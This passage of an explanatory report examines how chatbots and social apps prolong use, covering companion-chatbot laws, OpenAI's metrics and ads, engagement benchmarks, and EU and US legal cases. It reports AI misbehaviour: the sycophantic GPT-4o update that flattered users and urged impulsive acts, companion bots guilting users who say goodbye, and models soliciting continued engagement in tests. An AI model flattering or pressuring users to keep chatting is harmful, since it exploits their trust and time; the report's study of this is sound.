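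With reminders every three hours, someone who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every night would never see one, and someone who chats for seven hours without a pause would see two. The New York message also addresses a different problem. Most of the people in the Reddit studies already knew they were talking to software. One wrote in a forum studied by Shen and colleagues that "the hardest part is knowing it isn't real" and carrying on anyway. A suggestion to stop is closer to the break reminders that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled, though those came far more often.

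Ten of the twelve laws add protections for minors. Tobey and colleagues say these generally include reasonable measures to stop chatbots from maximising engagement, for example with points or rewards, or fostering emotional dependence. Companies must generally also give parents tools to manage screen time. Character.AI went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended roleplay for under-18s, as Moore and colleagues note.

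New York then passed a stricter law, signed on 28 October 2026, which restricts twelve categories of features for users under 18. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor objected in a memo to chatbots that simulate sadness when a child leaves, using guilt to extend the conversation. The law restricts replies that suggest the system has human emotions, along with flattery and unprompted emotional questions. It also limits the use of personal information that a child disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. That limit makes it harder for a chatbot to seem like a friend who is waiting, but it may also block useful answers. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks about a chocolate bar the next day, when the chatbot may not be allowed to take the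 allergy into account.

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, objects that the law could restrict tutoring and homework tools, because its definition can cover chatbots that are not marketed as companions. The objection has some merit. The law is clearest about pleading and hurt feelings, which already put users off. It is less clear about messages such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which expresses no sadness and asks no emotional question. A company could argue that the law allows this message, although the attorney general can add features to the law's list.

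A rule about how chatbots respond to goodbyes would be narrower and easier to check. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, recommends that the chatbots let conversations end naturally and show no jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. A regulator could test for this much as De Freitas and colleagues did, by sending each app 200 goodbyes and reading the replies. The rule could cover adults too. The participants in their experiments were all adults, and most of the new protections against emotional pressure cover only children.

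## ChatGPT and other assistants: saving time or holding attention

People usually come to a general assistant such as ChatGPT with a task, and a good answer lets them leave. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". The company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

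### What a return visit can show

Session length can be a misleading measure of an assistant's quality. Suppose two assistants help someone with a question about a tax form. One answers correctly in two minutes, while the other misunderstands twice and takes twelve. A company that counted minutes would prefer the second. The first would probably get more return visits, because the user remembers which one worked and chooses where to go next time when no conversation is under way. Keeping someone for a second hour also doesn't increase a company's count of daily users.

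A count of active users can't distinguish a person who asks one question from a person who chats for seven hours. Some people return because yesterday's answer was wrong. Others need help with a tax form once a year and look like lost customers, even though the assistant gave them the help they needed. A company that wants these people to return every day has to give them another reason to use the assistant.

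Habit is also a problem because it can look like lasting value, as it did in the return-visit model that Meta's researchers built. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), writes that use becomes "deeper and more persistent" as AI systems move "from novelty to habit", and that this predictability strengthens the company's economics. Her examples are homework, budgets and office work. A habit of getting useful help with those tasks doesn't harm users, but the company benefits from the habit whether or not the help is useful.

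### The update that flattered users

OpenAI had already drawn the wrong conclusion from return visits that spring, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began a full withdrawal three days later. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

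OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains the model with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A simplified version with two signals shows how a change of weights can do this:

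reward = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × user approval

Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan has a primary score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.6, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.2 and the primary score has the remaining 0.8, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.66. If each has a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The flattering reply wins whenever approval's weight is above 0.4, even if nobody at the company wants flattery. These numbers are invented, and the real system combines more signals.

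OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. They report that OpenAI had tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT. Users preferred the replies of one, known as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users excessively.

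OpenAI withdrew HH within days, although that version had done better on return visits, the measure the company would recommend that August. The complaints came from the chatbot's most vocal users, who mocked it for seeing potential in a "soggy cereal cafe" and may not have been typical. Most people quite possibly liked HH. If so, the case for withdrawing it depends on a judgement about how flattery affects people, which ratings and return visits can't show.

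OpenAI went back to its March version, though Sam Altman, its chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised to block future releases over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The second change seems more useful because it lets someone overrule the metric.

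### Five per cent more daily users

In October 2025, two months after the statement about time, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he said the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

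A daily-user target doesn't contradict what OpenAI had told the public, because it is not a target for minutes spent. But a company that sets a target for return visits has a stronger reason to produce them than one that only tracks them. It can also raise its daily count without attracting anyone new. If 1,000 people use ChatGPT on an average of 3.5 days a week, about 500 of them use it on any given day. To reach 525, each person would have to use it on one extra day roughly every six weeks. They might do so because the answers had improved or because the chatbot had become better company, and the daily count would rise by the same amount in either case.

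The safer version was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August. It was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let people choose the chatbot's personality, and announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of users, about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026), still chose GPT-4o each day, but some of them protested strongly.

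It is hard to argue that these users' time was wasted. They kept coming back, and when OpenAI tried to take the model away they said they wanted it, so their stated and revealed preferences agreed. Their time passes the regret test for now. A critic would have to show that they gave up something they would have valued more, or that the conversations harmed them in some other way.

### Advertising beside the answers

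OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no advertisements. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, OpenAI stated the principles that advertisements would not influence answers and that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

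According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI chose ads during the test by matching them to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. It labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer. It does not show them to users it believes are under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. People on the free plan can opt out, but then get fewer free messages a day.

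The advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries, with more than 100,000 advertisers. With over a billion weekly users, $1 billion is about a dollar per user per year. The invented video app from the first section would earn that from about seven hours of viewing. Advertising revenue is also small beside OpenAI's total revenue, which Friar put at an annual rate of more than $20 billion in 2025. OpenAI therefore has only a modest advertising motive to prolong conversations for now, though the motive will grow with the revenue.

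In most campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or bid for outcomes, so a person who quickly chooses a tent may be worth more to OpenAI than one who chats about camping all evening. This makes the business more like a search engine's than a video feed's, but every additional conversation still gives OpenAI another chance to show an advertisement.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes separate systems for writing replies and choosing advertisements. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical codes to find possible advertisements, and a language model nominates candidates. If the advertising system is slow or fails, the reply still appears.

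NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users have no access to the training process, so they can't check whether OpenAI has subtly biased answers towards a product. They can't check OpenAI's promise about time either, and have to rely on the company to keep it. Separating the system that writes replies from the one that handles ads may stop an advertiser from buying an answer, but it doesn't prevent a developer from training the first system to write replies that lead to more messages.

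Newer formats bring advertising closer to the conversation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an advertisement chat with an agent sponsored by the business. A month later, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* introduced picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. The picture advertisements take little extra time because the user is already waiting, but they give the company a small reason not to shorten the wait.

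OpenAI said in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. Neither result shows whether advertising changed how much time people spend using ChatGPT. OpenAI could test its promise by showing no advertisements to a random group of free users for a year, then publishing how the length and number of conversations changed for them and for free users who saw advertisements.

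### Testing models for hooks

Outsiders can't see how companies train their assistants, but they can test the models. In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues started from the dark patterns that designers had catalogued in apps and websites. They wrote example prompts meant to draw out six kinds of manipulative reply, used language models to produce more, and reviewed the results to get 660 prompts. They then collected one reply to each prompt from each of 14 models. Three language models, in some cases ones that were also being tested, judged whether each reply showed the pattern.

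One category is called "user retention". The table shows how often the judges found it.

| Developer | Models tested | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 41% | 84% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 65% | 95% |
| Mistral | 2 | 65% | 93% |
| Google | 3 | 78% | 91% |
| Meta | 1 | 97% | 97% |

The average was 77%, but the category's name is misleading. The judges looked for replies that foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. A warm reply to a lonely person could therefore count against a model even if the person then closed the app. A factual answer padded to three times its useful length would not count. The test also stops after one reply, so it can't measure whether anyone stays longer. And because the prompts were written to provoke these replies, the 77% is weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary use. All the models date from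 2024 or earlier.

HumaneBench is more relevant to users' time, because one of its principles is respect for their attention. Its maker, Building Humane Technology, is a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, according to Built In. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* reports that the benchmark tested 15 models on 800 realistic situations, such as a teenager's worries about body image, under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to follow humane principles, and instructions to disregard them.

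The models behaved acceptably by default, but 67% turned harmful when told to ignore human interests, according to ForkLog. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving acceptably. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also among the three models that scored the replies, so their results warrant some caution. The 67% covers honesty, safety and other principles as well as attention, so it doesn't show how many models became more demanding of people's time. The finding is most relevant to companies that build companion apps on somebody else's model, since they write the instructions.

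MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* tests newer models in longer conversations. It presents results for ten models, and its examples include GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6. A language model plays a user who secretly tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns, and another model judges the whole conversation. In emotional conversations, the models avoided "soliciting continued engagement" only 1.7% of the time.

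This result may rest on very little data. Each behaviour has six scenarios, so ten models produce 60 conversations, and one success in 60 is 1.7%. Experts who reviewed a sample of the benchmark's conversations thought that 71% put significant or extreme pressure on the model. An offer to keep talking may also be kind when someone is distressed. The result suggests that such offers are common across developers in these situations, but it can't show how many were unwelcome.

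None of these tests measures how much time users spend. A more direct test would give people real tasks, randomly remove the closing question from half of the assistant's replies, and record how long each person took to finish and whether they were glad of any extra conversation.

### Minutes saved and minutes added

The average person spends much less time on ChatGPT than on a feed. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that in mid-2025, more than 700 million weekly users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. That is about 25 messages per user per week. If writing each message and reading the reply took two minutes, the total would be 50 minutes a week, compared with more than 19 hours on social media and short video.

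Assistants can also save a lot of time. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) cites a study in which suggestions from a language model made experts 133.5% faster at labelling data, which cuts an hour's work to about 26 minutes. But the suggestions also moved the experts' decisions towards the model's, and the experts overlooked some rare but important concepts. If somebody has to find those mistakes later, part of the time saved is lost.

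Time savings are harder to value outside work, where over 70% of ChatGPT use took place by mid-2025, up from 53% a year earlier. Getting a recipe in one minute instead of ten saves nine minutes, but someone who spends an hour discussing recipes for fun saves no time and doesn't need to.

The most familiar complaint about assistants is that they prolong conversations. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, note that chatbots often end a reply by asking which of several things the user would like next. They object mainly that this directs users to the next step when they might otherwise have questioned the answer. The offers can also take up users' time, though how much depends on what they lead to.

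Suppose an assistant's offer of further help takes three seconds to read. If one offer in ten saves the user a minute of working out what to ask, the average net saving is three seconds per offer. If one in ten leads to a ten-minute diversion that the user regrets, the average loss is just over a minute. Both kinds of offer would raise the number of messages, but a developer could tell them apart by checking whether users who accept an offer use the result, for example by copying the text.

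Averages also hide the heaviest users. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that the extra use caused those outcomes, since people who are struggling may turn to a chatbot more. The heaviest users also don't seem to be mainly people who can't stop asking factual questions, since that pattern was rare in the Reddit entries Shen and colleagues studied.

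OpenAI's main response to long sessions is a break reminder, introduced with the August 2025 statement. In the published example, users see a question about whether this is a good time for a break and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which is clearly a way to stop. OpenAI said it would adjust when the reminders appear, but gave no interval and no evidence that they shorten sessions.

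### Slowing the chatbot down

People don't always want the quickest answer, because they may also want to learn something or feel that the work is theirs. Chen and Gero tested six "frictions", small obstacles added to each exchange with a chatbot. Twenty-four people wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with each of the six designs, and also with an ordinary chatbot and with no chatbot. They rated their sense of ownership of each paragraph from 1 to 5.

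| Design | Ownership | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| User must hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.0 | Not reported |
| User drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Reply is visible for 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 | Not reported |
| Reply is one sentence long | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| User must write at least 20 words and gets about half as many back | 3.9 | 3.4 |
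| Chatbot replies only with questions | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| No chatbot | 4.7 | – |

Every form of friction made the task slower and more demanding. People took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about twice as long when their prompts had to be at least 20 words long. The questions-only design took almost as long as the 20-word minimum, but people later remembered more of what they had written, scoring 0.78 out of 1 on a recall test compared with 0.38 after using the ordinary chatbot.

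The one-sentence design nearly tripled the number of prompts because people broke the job into small steps. That increase would look like a great success on an engagement dashboard. The extra prompts also came with a stronger sense of ownership and better memory, so more messages don't always mean that a chatbot is holding people against their will, or that it is serving them well.

Some frictions wasted time. One participant said this about the reply that kept disappearing, and another got past the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters. Someone who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts found the constant questions frustrating. Participants received a $30 gift card for about an hour's work, so the study can't show who would choose a slower chatbot at home.

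Writing these short paragraphs without a chatbot was faster on average than using any of the six designs, and it produced the highest scores for ownership and recall. Someone who wants to remember a paragraph and feel that it is their own may do best to write it without an assistant.

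## Lost time in European and American law

A service can waste a user's time without breaking any law. In 2026, regulators and courts in Europe and the United States dealt with autoplay, infinite scroll and similar features in several large cases, but those cases were mostly about whether the features had harmed people's health or whether a company had misled the public. A law that the European Commission proposed in November would come closer to protecting users' time.

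### Systemic risks under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each platform must look for "systemic risks" arising from the design or use of its service at least once a year (Article 34), and take reasonable and effective steps to reduce them (Article 35). The law sorts these risks into four groups. The first three cover illegal content, fundamental rights, and elections and public security. The fourth includes public health, the protection of children, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

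Regulators and courts use the term "addictive design" for features said to cause compulsive or excessive use. Article 34 does not mention addictive design, but DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) explains that it seems to fall within the fourth group. Recital 83, which guides how to read the law, refers to interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions".

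The Commission, which enforces these duties, therefore doesn't have to prove that a particular user fell ill. It can act against a company for failing to examine a risk or to reduce it. But the risk must be to something on the list, and the list doesn't include time that users merely regret spending.

This leaves the Commission arguing that the lost time did serious harm. For adults, the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the time was unwanted. In experiments by Allcott and colleagues, people clearly wanted to use social media less, but cutting down improved their well-being only slightly on average. Averages can hide severe effects on a minority, however, and the experiments did not include children.

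### TikTok's scroll and TikTok's feed

On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the DSA. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, and considered that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced their risks. It argued that the app could push users into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos. It also faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long children use the app at night and how often people open it.

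Autopilot is much like the second phase of a session in the two-selves model, when the user goes on to the next video without considering whether to stop. So the Commission described users losing control of their time, but had to present this as a risk to health.

The Commission considered TikTok's existing screen-time limits insufficient. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes TikTok's reply that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". The company promised to challenge them by every available means. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

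A second case, announced on 6 November, concerns what the recommender selects. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed shows people more and more of whatever they interact with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists they knew of no regulator anywhere that had previously taken enforcement action of this kind.

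Investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. Psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design helped them study about 20,000 videos. The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. The Commission argues that such videos can be harmless one at a time but damaging in chains of hundreds or thousands. This makes the amount of viewing part of the harm, but the subject still matters, because a thousand cooking videos would take just as long to watch and would not fit the Commission's case.

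The Commission also concluded that TikTok's remedies don't work, because its methods for varying the feed are ineffective, refreshing helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Liu and colleagues found that a similar button on YouTube removed most unwanted recommendations from the home page when automated accounts pressed it persistently, so the effect may depend on the platform and on how researchers test it. Outsiders can't easily settle the question for TikTok, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, though TikTok can examine and challenge the evidence. TikTok did not immediately respond to Martin's request for comment. It again faces a possible fine of up to 6% of turnover.

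The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as how long they watch. This would be a much bigger change than adding a pause or a timer, and one official said the case addressed "a business model". Sessions might still last as long as before, since people can stay up late watching videos they asked for.

Martin also describes a difficulty with measuring such harms. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Moehring and colleagues recommend long-running holdout groups because they reveal slow effects. Such groups are reasonable for testing a new layout or an extra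 notification, but much harder to defend when the company already has reason to think the change protects people.

### The Digital Fairness Act and the decision to keep scrolling

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply to far more companies than the DSA's rules on systemic risk. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which legislators wrote for a market that "pre-dated the data and attention economy". Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Act and the KIDS Act, a bill on children's safety online that the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions.

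*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users switch these features off.

"Excessive" describes a lost hour better than "compulsive" does, since people can overrun their plans without being addicted. But a regulator would need a standard for what counts as excessive. It could compare use with what the user planned, what the user later regrets, or what is usual for people of the same age, and these would give different answers. The woman with the laundry overran her plan by an hour, regretted 45 minutes, and may have watched no more than her neighbours did.

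An off switch for autoplay would have helped her most between 10:30 and 10:55, when dull videos started by themselves. It would not have stopped her from searching for holiday videos at 11:10. She would also have needed to find the switch beforehand, on an evening when she expected to watch for only half an hour.

Article 17's reference to AI means it would cover at least some chatbots. An off switch makes sense for daily streaks or unprompted messages, but it would be odd to ask people to find a setting that stops a companion chatbot from pleading when they say goodbye. Article 10 of the proposal may fit that tactic better. It prohibits interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and applies to every trader with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Lawyers would have to argue over whether a chatbot's reply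 is part of an interface.

Article 3(3), a less conspicuous clause of the proposal, may matter more for lost time than the off switch. European consumer law generally treats a practice as unfair if it falls short of professional standards and is likely to impair people's judgement so much that they take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Buying something and signing a contract are the obvious examples. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that Article 3(3) counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. They describe this as a clarification, since authorities had already come to interpret the old directive this way.

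On that reading, which is close to the bypass test, a company can treat a consumer unfairly by manipulating them into another half hour of scrolling, even if they spend no money and suffer no illness. A long session isn't unlawful in itself, because a better video also leads people to stay when they would otherwise have left. An authority would have to show that the feature impaired the person's ability to choose, and a temptation that people recognise and give in to would be a difficult case.

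Article 17 would avoid much of this argument. Under Article 5(4)(c), breaking any of the new digital fairness rules would be unfair in itself, so an authority would only need to show that the required switch was missing, without measuring users' regret or lost time. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases that affect much of the EU. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it.

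The two proposals use the same term but work differently. The Digital Fairness Act would protect consumers of all ages and leave most of the features on until a user turns them off. The KIDS Act would stop platforms from choosing what to show children based solely on engagement, and children would not have to find a setting or know that anything was wrong to be protected. Officials say the TikTok investigation inspired this rule.

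The word "solely" could weaken the rule, however. YouTube and Meta already combine behaviour with survey answers, so they could claim to comply already. Read literally, the rule would even permit a feed that gives viewing time a weight of 99% and a child's stated wishes 1%. The final law would need to specify how much the other signals must count.

### What €13.7 billion means in minutes

In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that this figure includes the value of lost time, but gives no breakdown. The proposal also deals with misleading prices, influencer marketing, video games and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so lost time may be a small or large part of the total.

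Officials had earlier estimated the financial harm from problems online at €7.9 billion a year or more, excluding lost time and damage to health. The new figure is larger even though it covers only the harm that the law would prevent, which suggests that lost time accounts for a good part of it. However, the earlier figure was a minimum, and the two estimates may rest on different methods.

Any such estimate has to multiply three quantities:

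value of time saved = number of people × hours saved per person × value of an hour

The last of these, the value of an hour, is the hardest to choose. The EU has about 450 million residents, so €13.7 billion is roughly €30 each. As an illustration, suppose all of it were lost time. At 50 cents an hour, close to the loss per excess hour in the American experiment, each resident would have to get back 61 hours a year, or ten minutes a day. At €15 an hour, which is nearer to a wage, each would have to get back only two hours a year, or 20 seconds a day.

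The same sum in euros would make the law's effect on people's evenings seem large at the first price and trivial at the second. A critic who thinks €13.7 billion is too high or too low therefore needs to know which price the officials used. Time spent trying to cancel a subscription probably deserves a higher price than time spent on a feed, because nobody enjoys it.

### Complaints from both sides

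Before the Commission published its proposal, technology companies argued that it was unnecessary. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing EU law already covers these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The industry group ACT listed four such laws, including the DSA and the 2005 directive, and warned that overlapping rules would create legal uncertainty.

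The objection about overlap has some merit, because the DSA already prohibits platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. But according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, that ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data-protection law already regulates. A game with daily streaks or a companion app could fall outside it. The 2005 directive covers all traders, but an authority has to make a new case against each design, which is slow. The blog also describes 12 months as a short time to redesign so many interfaces, which seems fair.

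Digital-rights campaigners think the proposal is too weak. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that it leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies have tested and profited from. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it worried about disrupting business models and the consumer's experience.

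Earlier evidence supports the objection about effort. Many Americans in Liu and colleagues' survey did not know about YouTube's "not interested" button, and few people in the *Digital Addiction* experiment used an app to limit their phone time before researchers encouraged them to set limits. An off switch will therefore do little for most people unless companies have to show it to them.

Domínguez de Olazábal adds that 58% of respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. This is weaker evidence of what the public wants, because people who answer a consultation usually care about the subject and the percentage leaves out respondents who opposed any action.

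The default matters most for people who have never thought about autoplay, because they will probably keep whichever setting the company chose. A default of "off" might save them many hours, or deprive them of a convenience they would have liked. A company could find out which is more common by changing the default for a random group and later asking people which version they preferred.

Campaigners also fear a repeat of cookie banners, the consent notices on European websites. Companies could bury the switch or keep asking people to reverse their choice until everyone is tired of the law. But the proposal bans repeated attempts to make people change their decisions, and Article 29 prohibits any design that undermines compliance with the new rules. They also worry that a company accused of manipulation might answer that users could have switched the feature off. That worry seems harder to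 dismiss, because the proposal does not make clear whether this would be a defence.

### The Los Angeles verdict

American plaintiffs have relied largely on negligence, under which someone who carelessly causes an injury has to pay for it. The first such case to reach a jury concerned a young woman known in court as K.G.M. She had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said the apps had contributed to her anxiety and depression. Scientific American reports that in March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users of the risks. The jury awarded $6 million. The judge refused a new trial in June.

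Under California law, the jury had to decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing her illness, even if it wasn't the only cause. Meta argued that a difficult home life explained her problems. Neither side could show what she would have been like at 20 if she had never opened Instagram, and a distressed child may turn to an app because of the distress.

Research on larger groups doesn't resolve the doubt. Scientific American mentions studies that liken the addictive effect of social media to that of gambling, and others in which moderate users had higher well-being than young people who did not use social media. The second result may only mean that children with more friends are more likely to use these apps. Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told* reports that a Meta safety executive told a jury in Tennessee she could not "rule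 out" addiction to Instagram but had seen no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use". The difference between those terms matters a great deal to a plaintiff who has to prove an injury, though it may matter very little to someone who keeps losing evenings to the app.

### Section 230 and the length of a session

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, gives American companies another defence, one that concerns time more directly. It says that an online service cannot be treated as the publisher of material that other people provide, which protects platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. The question in these cases is whether it also protects how a platform presents those posts.

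In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits against social media companies, ruled that Section 230 blocked product-design claims about endless feeds, the lack of default limits on session length, and the lack of blocks on use at night or during school. To fix those things, a company would have to publish less of what its users had posted. She allowed claims about poor parental controls and the lack of tools for users to limit their own time, because a company could add such tools without changing what it publishes.

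The ruling removed some of the claims that come closest to a complaint about lost time. Plaintiffs could still argue that Instagram should have offered them a timer, but not that it should have set one for them. In October 2024 the judge also limited the states' claims that Meta's design was unfair, but allowed their deception claims to go ahead.

The California judge in charge of the state-court cases took a broader view and let the negligence claims proceed on the theory that features such as infinite scroll can do harm whatever the posts contain. That theory depends on the same distinction between time and content that makes lost time a separate harm. If only certain videos hurt people, Section 230 applies because the complaint is about what users posted, whereas a complaint that the scrolling itself hurts them is about the company's own product. In practice, harm from scrolling is hard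 to separate from harm from content, because people scroll to see the content.

### Targets for minutes and targets for visits

The trials also made public Meta's goals for how much time people spent. In Los Angeles, K.G.M.'s lawyers showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg aimed to increase that time by more than 10%. They also showed a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram, under which average daily use would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that the company had once set goals for time spent but had since changed its approach.

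Instagram's top data scientist similarly told a Tennessee jury that the aim was to increase the number of sessions by teenagers, not the time they spent, though he admitted that time had been rising too (Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*).

A target for the number of sessions gives a company less reason to prolong each visit, but more sessions can still raise the total time. A teenager who opens Instagram 20 times a day for two minutes each time spends 40 minutes on it. Three more visits of the same length bring the total to 46 minutes, the milestone for 2026. Frequent short visits also add time spent refocusing afterwards, which the log doesn't record.

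Neither kind of target is illegal, and television channels have always wanted people to watch for longer. Lawyers use such documents to show that the company planned for heavy use and so should have looked into the consequences, and to contradict executives who told the public otherwise.

### Two hours a day for teenagers

Two further trials of Meta began in the summer of 2026. In the first, which opened on 27 July, Tennessee claimed that Meta had concealed harm to teenagers' mental health. The state's attorney general told the jury that the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. A coalition of states brought a larger case, which went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. The states alleged that Meta had designed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications to exploit adolescents' weaknesses and maximise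 engagement, as Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) explains. They also accused Meta of misleading the public and collecting data from children under 13.

Both cases ended in a settlement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists Tennessee among the 51 participating states and territories. Texas reached a separate agreement worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

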